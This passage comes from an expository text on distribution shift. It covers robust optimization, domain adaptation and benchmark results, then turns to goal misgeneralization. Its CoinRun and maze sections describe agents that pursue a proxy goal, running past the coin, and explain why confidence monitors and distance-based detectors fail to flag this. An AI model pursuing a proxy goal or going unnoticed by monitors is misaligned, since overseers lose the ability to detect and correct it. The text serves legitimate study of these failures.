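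Another experiment tested a change in physics instead of an attack. An agent moved a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 400 steps. During robust training, the algorithm replaced each new state with a nearby worse one. The table gives the average number of steps over 1,000 trials.

| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
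| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Training for robustness did not reduce performance in the original environment and greatly improved it in the harder ones. However, the task has only a few variables, and a heavier pole matches the cost function better than most real shifts do, because its effect resembles small errors in predicting the next state.

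### Adversarial training and classification error

Adversarial training, the standard defence against images altered to fool a classifier, also trains on worst-case inputs. It limits the change to each input separately, while W1 and W2 limit an average across inputs, which allows a few inputs to change much more than the rest. In the alarm example, changing each reading by at most 0.25 causes no errors, but changing the readings by an average of 0.25 can cause a 50% error rate.

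Le, Dao and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on image classifiers in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. Their attack first searches for misclassified images near each original, then sets how much probability to move to each one it finds. The table gives one network's lowest accuracy on each image collection under any of the attacks they compared. Distance is the largest change in any pixel value, and the radius is 8/255 for the CIFAR collections and 4/255 for ImageNet.

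| Collection | No attack | Limit on each image | W2 limit | W1 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85% | 56% | 25% | 13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 28% | 4% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 53% | 25% | 3% | 0% |

A good score in an ordinary adversarial test is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform well under a Wasserstein shift of the same nominal size. The true worst-case score may be even lower, because a better attack could find more errors.

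Le and colleagues also found a problem with the loss. Developers care about errors, but they usually train with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. With two classes, suppose model A gives the correct class a probability of 0.499 on 99 images and 1 on the hundredth, for an average loss of 0.688. Model B gives it 0.501 on all 100, for a loss of 0.691. Model A has the lower loss even though it misclassifies 99 of the images and model B misclassifies none.

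Le and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible for the worst-case loss at every positive radius. A loss always ranks models in the same order as their robust error only if it is, in effect, the error count, rescaled and with a constant added for each label. The reversal also occurred between trained CIFAR-10 networks, one of which had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than another. Solving the DRO problem exactly would not remove this mismatch.

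### Choosing the radius

One approach is to make ρ just large enough to cover the sampling error, so that the ball contains the true training distribution. In high dimensions that radius is enormous, and it is unrelated to how far the deployment data will move. Sinha and colleagues set the penalty for the digits at 0.04 times the average length of an image vector, then calculated the radius it implied. This convention is convenient but does not predict any shift.

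A radius large enough to include a real shift may also include absurd distributions. In the earlier image example, brightening a photograph moved it by 11.1, while erasing a distant pedestrian moved it by at most 6.9. A ball of radius 11.1 around a set of street photographs therefore includes both the brighter photographs and photographs of empty roads still labeled "pedestrian". To do well on the mislabeled photographs, a model would have to predict "pedestrian" for empty roads.

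For the linear model, the effect of an excessive radius is easy to calculate. Since |y − w·x| is at least |y| − |w||x|,

average |y − w·x| + ρ|w| ≥ average |y| + (ρ − average |x|) · |w|

Once ρ reaches the average length of the inputs, the best choice is w = 0, and the model ignores its input. A ball of that size includes the distribution in which every input has moved to the origin and so carries no information. Minimax regret training reduces this kind of pessimism by comparing the loss on each distribution with the best loss achievable on it.

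Some shifts lie outside the ball at any radius. Sinha et al. and Le et al. both assign an infinite transport cost to changing a label, so every distribution in the ball has the same label frequencies as the training data. This excludes, for example, a winter rise in the proportion of patients with flu.

### Reweighting the data instead of moving them

A ball built on KL divergence can cover the flu season, because it allows changes in how often each kind of example occurs. Its dual is

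max over Q with KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ ρ of E_Q ℓ = min over λ > 0 of [ λρ + λ log E_P exp(ℓ/λ) ]

The worst distribution weights each training example in proportion to exp(ℓ/λ), so high-loss examples get more weight. If a model misclassifies one of four equally likely readings, a radius of 0.144 is enough to raise that reading's probability from 1/4 to 1/2.

A KL ball around the training data contains only distributions over examples that already occur in it, because the divergence is infinite otherwise. If a model makes no errors on its training data, no reweighting can raise its error rate, however large the radius. Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so KL-based training has few errors to reweight.

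Group DRO restricts the reweighting to subgroups that the developer has identified in advance, such as hospitals or age groups, and minimizes the average loss in the worst one:

minimize over θ the value of: max over groups g of E[ ℓ(θ; Z) | g ]

Suppose 10% of patients are over 65. Model A is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 40% of older ones, or 8.5% overall. Model B is wrong for 8% and 15%, or 8.7% overall. Ordinary training selects A because it minimizes average loss, while group DRO selects B because it minimizes the loss on the worst group. If the share of older patients rises to half, A's error rate becomes 22.5% and B's 11.5%. The loss on any mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it never exceeds the loss on the worst group. This bound does not cover groups missing from the training data or changes within a group.

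### Making training and deployment data look alike

A second strategy changes the representation instead of the training distribution. It requires labelled "source" data from training and unlabelled "target" data from deployment. If a network represents both the same way, a classifier trained on the source may also work on the target.

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, used three networks. A feature extractor computes the representation, a classifier predicts labels from it, and a "critic" estimates W1 between the source and target representations. The critic approximates the 1-Lipschitz function in the dual form of W1, with a penalty that keeps its slope close to 1. Each round trains the critic for five steps on 32 examples from each side, then updates the other two networks to reduce

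classification loss on the source + a constant × estimated W1

Earlier methods used a domain classifier instead of the critic. Once the classifier separates the two distributions perfectly, small changes to the representation barely affect its output, so the feature extractor gets no useful signal. W1 still shows which changes would bring the distributions closer.

The table gives the average accuracy over 12 source–target pairs in each of two collections. CORAL is a method that matches covariances.

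| Method | Product reviews | Photographs of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 77.8% | 85.4% |
| Domain classifier | 80.7% | 87.7% |
| MMD | 81.2% | 92.0% |
| CORAL | 82.2% | 90.8% |
| W1 | 82.4% | 92.7% |

Every kind of matching helped on average. The methods differed by less than 2 percentage points on the reviews but by about 5 on the photographs, where W1 and MMD did best. Shen and colleagues reported the best result for each method from a grid of settings. Picking the best setting apparently requires target labels, which a real user would not have.

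Their theory bounds the error on the target:

target error ≤ source error + 2K · W1 + e*

K is a Lipschitz constant for the classifiers, and e* is the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve on source and target. Training reduces the first two terms. Nobody can measure e* without target labels, and matching the representations can increase it.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the lowest combined error that one classifier can achieve on source and target rises from 0 to its maximum. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −1/2 have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those below 3/2 have label 1. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is right for every input. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target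 input spreads both evenly from 0 to 1, so W1 and every other distance between them are zero. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any classifier's error rates on the two therefore add up to 100%, so one that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target input.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) describes a case where labelled source data and unlabelled target data are not enough to identify the good representation. Each input has two features between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 if the second is positive. The features always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Each feature alone has the same distribution in the source and the target, and each predicts the source labels perfectly. On the target, however, a classifier that uses the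 second feature is always right, and one that uses the first is always wrong.

Differences in label frequencies cause a further problem. Suppose 10% of source patients and 30% of target patients have flu. If the representations have the same distribution in both groups, the classifier predicts flu at the same rate in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source then diagnoses flu in 10% of target patients, so it misdiagnoses at least 20% of all target patients. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, but in this example it only guarantees an error of at least 2.3%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that match representations this way "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ.

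Training a classifier to match feature distributions between source and target data can reduce its accuracy on the target. Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this when they adapted classifiers between digit datasets with different label frequencies. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations, then declined slowly while source accuracy kept improving. An appendix to *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives an example where matching does worse than random guessing on the target, although a classifier trained only on the source works there.

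Distance can also mislead developers about when adaptation is possible. Johansson and colleagues constructed two problems. In the first, the source data cover every region of the target, so a developer could correct the shift by reweighting. In the second, the source data leave part of the target uncovered, yet MMD was smaller than in the first. They propose measuring how much of the target lies where source data are scarce, which gave 0 for the first problem and 0.33 for the second.

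### Comparisons with plain training

Developers often have training data from several sources but no deployment data, and hope that the model will work on a new source. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark for this problem with seven datasets and nine baseline algorithms. In its experiments, plain training, carefully implemented, matched the state of the art on all seven datasets. Earlier studies had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, so their reported gains were hard to compare.

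Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. This objection applies to DRO, whose main setting is the radius. A developer who tunes the radius on deployment labels already has the information that robust training was supposed to make unnecessary.

Results were similar on WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of real-world shifts that includes the Camelyon17 tissue slides. Group DRO and CORAL generally did no better than plain training, except that group DRO improved performance on the worst-performing subgroup in a dataset of online comments.

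Plain training did not solve the problem either. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports its DomainBed accuracy as 98.0% on rotated digits but only 46.1% on wildlife photographs from new locations. It also compares methods in three test conditions labelled +90%, +80% and −90%, apparently according to how a misleading feature relates to the label.

| Method | +90% | +80% | −90% |
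|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.8% | 69.1% | 21.1% |
| Group DRO | 68.0% | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| MMD matching | 68.1% | 69.4% | 22.5% |
| Domain classifier | 69.3% | 69.9% | 21.8% |
| Direct-effect method | 67.7% | 68.6% | 59.9% |

Neither group DRO nor matching made much difference when the relation reversed. The paper's own method did, so the condition was not hopeless.

Two papers offer explanations for why the additional methods often fail to help. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that adding a robustness penalty raises the training error, which hurts performance on new data. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training loss. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, attribute the differences between methods to a trade-off between training error and model complexity. They recommend plain training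 with ordinary regularization, choosing its strength by holding out each source in turn and testing on it. For the linear model above, this is the same as choosing ρ for Wasserstein DRO, so their advice is compatible with robust training and gives a practical way to set its radius.

### Language models and diffusion models

Robust optimization has since spread to language models. Developers commonly train these models on human preferences by showing people pairs of answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. Users may have different preferences from the people who compared the answers. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) adds DRO to a method that trains the model to reproduce the difference in reward between two answers.

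The computation depends on which distance defines the ball. A Wasserstein ball leads to a penalty on the gradient of the loss, the counterpart of the weight penalty in a linear model. A KL ball again leads to reweighting the examples. Using the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared difference between the probability ratio and 1, requires solving for only one extra number.

Sahu and Wells prove that the squared error in the estimated parameters shrinks at the rate d/n, for d parameters and n comparisons, where earlier analyses of robust preference training gave √(d/n). Ignoring constants, 100 parameters and 10,000 comparisons give 0.01 instead of 0.1. Training without robustness has the same d/n rate. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the data cover all the relevant directions, which greatly simplifies a real language model. In experiments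 on expressing emotions, balancing several objectives, and helpful and harmless dialogue, the method outperformed earlier robust and ordinary methods when the mixture of preferences changed.

For diffusion models, Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, calculated how much of the error more data can remove. These models generate data by removing noise in steps, guided by the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. If the deployment distribution is within a W2 distance ρ of the training distribution, the average squared error in this gradient is at most of order

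1 / ( n (T − t₀) t₀^(d/2) ) + ρ² / ( t₀ (T − t₀) )

where t₀ and T are the earliest and latest noise levels and the dimension d is fixed. The first term is the cost of having only n samples. For data on a k-dimensional flat subspace, k replaces d in this term. The second term is the cost of the shift, and neither more data nor lower-dimensional data reduces it. The estimator that achieves this bound doesn't need to know ρ, so nobody has to choose a radius.

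Luo and colleagues illustrate the result with a three-dimensional example in which t₀ = 0.05 and T = 1. At a radius of 0.2, their formula limits the error to 1.76 with 5,000 samples and to 1.64 with 50 million. Halving the radius reduces the part of the limit due to the shift from 1.64 to 0.41. The measured errors stayed below these limits and also grew roughly with the square of the radius. Luo and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this quadratic growth when t₀ is small. However, the constants in their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 8,000, so the theory describes how the unavoidable error grows with the shift much more precisely than it describes the size of that error.

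## CoinRun: an agent that runs past the coin

A harmful shift usually shows up in a classifier or forecaster as extra errors. An agent that chooses actions can also fail by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for certain outcomes and adjusts its policy, the rule that chooses its actions, so that it collects more reward. They contrast goal misgeneralization with a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach much worse outcomes.

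Goal misgeneralization can happen even if the designers specify the reward perfectly, because several goals may lead to the same behaviour in training, and the reward cannot distinguish between them. Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions: training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training but not in the new situation. They expect agents to learn the proxy if it is easier to learn, for example because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback.

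### The experiment

CoinRun is a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test agents on unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle is fatal, and only the coin earns a reward. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

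Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin next to a wall at the right end. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, but generally ignored the coin. Going right and getting the coin had required the same actions throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

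The success rate alone does not show whether an agent is seeking the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, but a script that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right wall with the coin in view behind it.

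When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it much less often in testing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result, in which an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to get coins wherever they were.

The distance between the training and test positions of the coin changed little in either case. Suppose a level has length 1 and the test coins are spread evenly along it. W1 between the training and test positions is then 0.50 if the training coin is always at the right end, 0.49 if 2% of training coins are placed at random, and 0.40 if all training coins are spread over the last fifth of the level. So even a distance computed on the one variable that matters would not have predicted which agents fail. Failure depended on whether training included some levels in which going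 right was not enough. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the broader problem of predicting an agent's behaviour in new environments from how it was trained, using more than 100 training procedures.

### What the agent had learned

The agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but about the same with and without a coin.

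In another test, the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Apparently the actor had learned to go right, and the critic had learned to assign a high value to the wall.

To say that an agent pursues the wrong goal, one needs evidence that it pursues a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations for a path τ, one in which an agent with some goal R produced it and another in which a fixed rule d did:

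p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · prior(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals and the second over possible rules. They define a policy as showing goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new situation and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. They tested this on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of coming from an agent was 99.99% for a path that led to the goal's old location and 7% for one that wandered at random unless it met a memorized route. These sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, so the diagnosis in CoinRun depends on observing behaviour.

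### How pixel distance ranks a moved coin

According to *Plasticine* (2025), Procgen, the suite of games that includes CoinRun, produces images of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each. An illustrative calculation shows how W1 between such images might treat the moved coin. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and the coin fills a square of 5 by 5 pixels. Moving it changes 25 pixels at the old position and 25 at the new one, or 1.2% of the image. If each colour value there changes by 0.5, the image moves a Euclidean distance of

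0.5 × √(50 × 3) = 6.1

Pairing every image with its altered copy is one possible transport plan, so W1 is at most 6.1. It is lower if some images show no coin.

Now suppose the coin stays in place but a new background makes the same 4,000 pixels lighter by 0.2 in every image. All images move by the same amount in the same direction, so W1 is exactly

0.2 × √(4,000 × 3) = 21.9

If the agent plays equally well against the new background, W1 is more than three times as large for a harmless change as for the one that makes the agent miss the coin. With a realistic number of images, sampling error could also hide the coin's effect on W1.

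### An agent that can ask for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent could avoid the failure by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. They trained one agent with the coin at the right end and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help in a test level, the expert chose the action for that step.

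Each experiment covered 1,000 levels. Trinh and colleagues compared methods at the same rate of asking for help, rather than subtracting a penalty for help from the reward.

The first five methods used the agent's own uncertainty about what to do. At each step the agent gives every action a score, called a logit, converts the scores to probabilities, and draws an action at random according to them. It asked for help if one of these signals crossed a threshold:

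- the probability of the most likely action was low;
- the highest logit was low;
- the probability of the action it drew was low;
- the logit of the action it drew was low;
- the entropy of the probabilities was high.

The thresholds were set using the training levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability fell below the 20th percentile of the training values. Trinh and colleagues found that with this threshold, the agent asked in very close to 20% of steps in the test levels, and other percentiles matched about as closely. The signals therefore had nearly the same distribution in testing as in training, so a KS statistic computed on them would have been close to zero. The expert's actions also affected which images the agent saw, but the match suggests that monitoring the agent's confidence would have revealed little about the shift.

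All five signals increased the reward compared with no help, even when the agent rarely requested it, and the signals did not differ significantly from each other. However, the agent mostly requested help at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training. It rarely did so when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, so the requests usually came after the mistake.

Trinh and colleagues then tried to detect the misplaced coin in the images with an anomaly detector called Deep-SVDD. It trains a network φ to map ordinary images as close as possible to a fixed centre c, and scores a new image by its distance from that centre:

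training: minimize the average of |φ(xᵢ) − c|²

score: s(x) = |φ(x) − c|²

Ordinary images end up inside a small sphere, and the detector flags images that fall outside it. But the training loss does not reward the network for placing images with a misplaced coin outside the sphere. A network that mapped every image to the sphere's center, c, would have a loss of zero and detect nothing, so designers have to restrict the network to prevent this.

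One version of the detector used the raw images and the other used the agent's latent representation, taken from just before the output layer. The latent version was clearly better than the action signals, but the raw version was barely better. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin is hard to detect in raw images because it takes up few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters.

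Asking the expert for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than all five action signals and about as well as Deep-SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because many of them come early, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin. The latent version of Deep-SVDD also triggered requests throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of the coin. The gain in reward is therefore poor evidence that any of these methods detected the shift, because help from a competent expert raises the reward whatever triggered the request.

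### Policies trained on the test levels

To find out how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly on the test levels to choose between the agent's action and the expert's at each step. One policy received the raw image and the other received the agent's latent representation. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone. They serve as an upper bound, because a real user would not have rewards from deployment to train on.

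| Input to the policy | Steps with help, coin present | Steps with help, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy with raw images asked the expert for help only when the coin was present. The other policy tended to ask near ledges, where the expert could decide whether and how far to jump. This was a good strategy even without information about the coin, because the coin was often on a ledge. The image therefore contained information about the coin that the agent's representation apparently lacked.

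This evidence is indirect, because if asking near ledges works well, a policy may never learn to use the coin, even if the representation contains it. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to detect the coin from the representation, much as Li and colleagues did for outliers with their oracle. Some agents may retain a trace of the coin. When Langosco and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced the critic, the coin sometimes stood out, though the wall was at least as prominent.

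Trinh and colleagues blame PPO, the standard algorithm they used for training, which they say fails to capture things that are not immediately relevant to the reward. One game is weak evidence for such a general claim. The coin was also highly relevant, since it was the only source of reward, but it was redundant because the wall was always next to it in training.

### When a representation leaves out the coin

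The experiment illustrates a general limit on detection. Let X be an image from training, let T(X) be the same image with the coin moved, and let h be the representation. Suppose that h ignores the coin completely, so that for every image x

h(T(x)) = h(x)

Then h(T(X)) and h(X) have the same distribution, so every distance between them is zero, including W1, MMD, total variation and the KS statistic. The same is true of distances on anything computed from h, such as action probabilities. A two-sample test would raise an alarm no more often than its false-alarm rate, however many images it used.

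If the policy chooses its actions from h, it also acts the same way wherever the coin is, so the missing feature both causes the failure and hides the shift.

The conclusion changes little if the representation depends slightly on the coin's position. Suppose moving the coin shifts h(x) by at most ε. Pairing each image with its altered copy gives an average distance of at most ε, so W1 between the representations is also at most ε. Ordinary differences between batches of levels could easily produce a larger distance.

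Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use Fano's inequality to limit what any detector can do with a trace of information. If a feature has two equally likely values and the representation carries I bits of information about it, the error rate e of any method that guesses the value satisfies

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I

With a tenth of a bit, the method is wrong at least 32% of the time. In one example, a network trained without labels on photographs of faces responded only weakly to regions such as the eyebrows and mouth, so a detector built on it failed to recognize unfamiliar facial expressions.

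Training may actively remove unneeded features. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove this for an idealized form of training that minimizes

I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

where I(x; z) is the information that the representation z carries about the input x, I(z; y) is the information it carries about the label y, and β sets the balance between them. If every training image is an X-ray, the features that mark it as an X-ray do not help to distinguish diseases, so the ideal representation drops them. In practice, detectors built on networks trained on medical images missed 53% of handwritten digits at a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images. With no information at all they would have missed about 95%, so the networks had evidently kept some. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) predicts that this collapse is severe when all the training images share one visual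 context and mild for varied collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Tests on those two collections may therefore make detectors look more reliable than they would be in a hospital.

This proof assumes that the dropped features are independent of the ones the task needs, so it does not apply directly to CoinRun, where the coin and the wall always appeared together. An ideal representation could keep either one, and the proof does not determine which.

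One remedy is to compute distances on representations from a network that was not trained on the task. Yang, Kar and colleagues used DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and measured each image's distance to nearby training images. This method missed only 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of images showing unfamiliar classes within the same domain. They therefore used it as a first filter and passed the remaining images to an ordinary detector. A misplaced coin is a change within the same domain, so the filter might well miss it.

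### When behaviour diverges

The argument compares images that differ only in the coin, but moving the coin can also change what happens later. In training, the level ends when the agent gets the coin next to the wall. In testing, an agent that misses the coin can stay at the wall until time runs out.

Suppose a training level takes 100 steps and the agent spends the last 5 next to the wall, so wall images make up 5% of the training data. If the agent misses the coin in a test level and stays at the wall until step 1,000, wall images make up about 90% of the images from that level. The total variation distance between the training and test images is then at least 0.85, even if the representation doesn't encode the coin at all. A monitor could detect this shift easily, but only after the agent had run past the coin, which is consistent with the requests for help at the far wall.

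In CoinRun the agent can sometimes go back for the coin, so a late alarm may still be useful. It would not be useful if the failure did irreversible harm. If the game ended every level at the wall, whether or not the agent had the coin, there would not even be a late alarm.

### Faults that detectors find easily

Detectors do much better when a fault changes the data they monitor. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The agent receives only eight numbers, which describe the craft's position, motion, tilt and leg contact with the ground. The study fitted the detectors to 30 ordinary runs and then introduced nine kinds of fault, each in 20 runs of up to 500 steps.

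A detector's score can drift during an ordinary run. In runs without a fault, one detector distinguished late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.81. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each step after the start of a fault with the same step in a run without one. For each fault, the table shows the detector with the highest AUROC and the average number of steps before it raised an alarm. A value of 334, the maximum, means that it never raised one.

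| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0 |
| Sudden jump in the readings | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0 |
| Stuck engine control | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45 |
| Enlarged movements | Transition model | 0.927 | 297 |
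| Gradually enlarged movements | Transition model | 0.869 | 326 |
| Delayed readings | Transition model | 0.697 | 323 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | Transition model | 0.636 | 334 |

The time-series detector computes statistics such as the mean and variance of the latest readings. The density estimate flags readings that were rare in ordinary runs, and the transition model flags steps whose outcome differs from what it predicted from the craft's state and action.

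Corrupted sensors were easy to detect because they produced values or sequences that ordinary runs rarely contain. Delayed readings were much harder to detect because each is an ordinary reading that arrives up to ten steps late. A coin in the middle of a level poses a similar difficulty because the coin itself is familiar and only its position is unfamiliar.

The transition model raised alarms very late, even when its AUROC was high, because its threshold was the highest score it had given to any ordinary step set aside for calibration. It also detected large faults better than small ones. Its AUROC was 0.93 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size, but 0.61 when they were only 15% larger than normal.

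These results come from one agent in one environment without images. None of the nine faults separates the intended goal from a proxy, so a detector that scores well here could still miss goal misgeneralization.

### Later work on asking for help

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should ask an expert for help. They used 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks. The expert is not available during training, so the methods cannot learn from it when to ask. To choose the thresholds for asking, they simulated deployment on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert.

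No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, this time with a probability chosen in the simulation, again did surprisingly well. Methods based on the agent's logits did significantly better than Deep-SVDD in 10 environments, although Deep-SVDD had been ahead in the coin experiment. Danesh and colleagues also trained upper-bound policies on the test conditions. In 15 environments, policies given raw observations did better than those given only the agent's internal representation or outputs. This suggests that agents' representations often lack information about when help is needed, and not just in CoinRun. The study's CoinRun test levels differ in difficulty, not in the position of the coin, so it does not repeat the test of goal misgeneralization.

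*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) shows that, in general, any agent whose requests for help become an ever smaller share of its steps can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even if its mentor can always avoid catastrophe. Rare requests can be enough if the agent can apply what it learns from the mentor to similar situations, an assumption called local generalization. The guarantee then depends on how one measures similarity. Under a distance that ignores the coin, two images can be identical even though the agent should go right in one and turn back in the other.

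Armstrong and colleagues had their agent ask a person about the goal instead of individual actions. Their method, ACE, first collects images from 50 test levels without any rewards. It compares them with the training data and proposes two reward functions, which in CoinRun corresponded to reaching the right end and getting the coin. A person looks at an example image for each and picks the right reward function, which the agent then uses to train on the test levels. This agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two reward functions, without asking anyone, got it in 65.4%.

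ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how it finds the two candidates. It also needs images from deployment before the agent can be trusted there. But it does not depend on the size of the shift. Like Detectron, the hospital test that trains classifiers to disagree about new patients, it looks for explanations that fit the training data equally well but make different predictions on the new data.

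## Maze experiments on which goal an agent learns

In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels made the agent much less likely to run past it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many such levels an agent needs and whether a different training method would require fewer.

The main example is a maze of 13 by 13 cells, where each cell has a 25% chance of being a wall. A simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top-left corner in most training levels. In those levels, the proxy goal "go to the corner" leads to the same behaviour as "go to the cheese".

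### Levels that separate two goals

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Every level with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than a constant C. The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can go to the corner and wait until time runs out, earning a return of zero.

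In a proxy-distinguishing shift, levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy have probability α in training and a larger probability β in deployment. Goal misgeneralization is most likely when α is close to 0, and does the most harm when β is close to 1. Moving the cheese does not always separate the goals, because in about 7% of levels with randomly placed cheese, walls cut it off from the mouse and every policy gets no reward.

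### What distances reveal about the shift

Total variation is at least as large as the difference in the probability of any one event. "The level is distinguishing" is one such event, so

TV(training, deployment) ≥ β − α

In principle, then, total variation is always above zero under a proxy-distinguishing shift. In the cheese maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues put the cheese in a random open cell in a share α of the training levels and in all the deployment levels. In the remaining training levels, the cheese is in the corner. A random cell is the corner with probability 1/169, so the total variation between training and deployment is exactly (1 − α) · 168/169.

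W1 depends on how far the cheese moves. If distance is measured in steps, ignoring walls, the average cell is 12 steps from the corner, so W1 between the cheese positions is 12(1 − α). If the cheese is always in the corner in training and always one cell to the right of it in deployment, total variation is 1 but W1 is only one step. Despite this small W1, a mouse that enters the corner from below and waits there gets no cheese.

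Some harmless changes give a much larger W1. If every mouse starts in the bottom-right corner instead of a random cell, its starting position moves by about 12 steps on average. The cheese stays in the top-left corner, so the two goals still agree.

*GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) gives the general relation for a finite set of points:

d_min · TV ≤ W1 ≤ d_max · TV

Here d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest distances between two different points. In this maze they are 1 and 24 steps, so when the total variation is 1, W1 can be anywhere from 1 to 24.

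W1 works even less well when measured on the agent's observations. The agent receives a grid of zeros and ones, with separate layers for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. Moving the cheese changes two entries, a Euclidean distance of about 1.4 however far the cheese moves. W1 between the starting observations in training and deployment is at most about 1.5, because a transport plan can pair levels with nearly identical walls. But two random wall layouts differ in about 63 cells, and even the nearest of 10,000 layouts differs from a given one in about 40. An estimate of W1 from 10,000 training levels and 10,000 deployment levels would therefore exceed 6 even with no shift.

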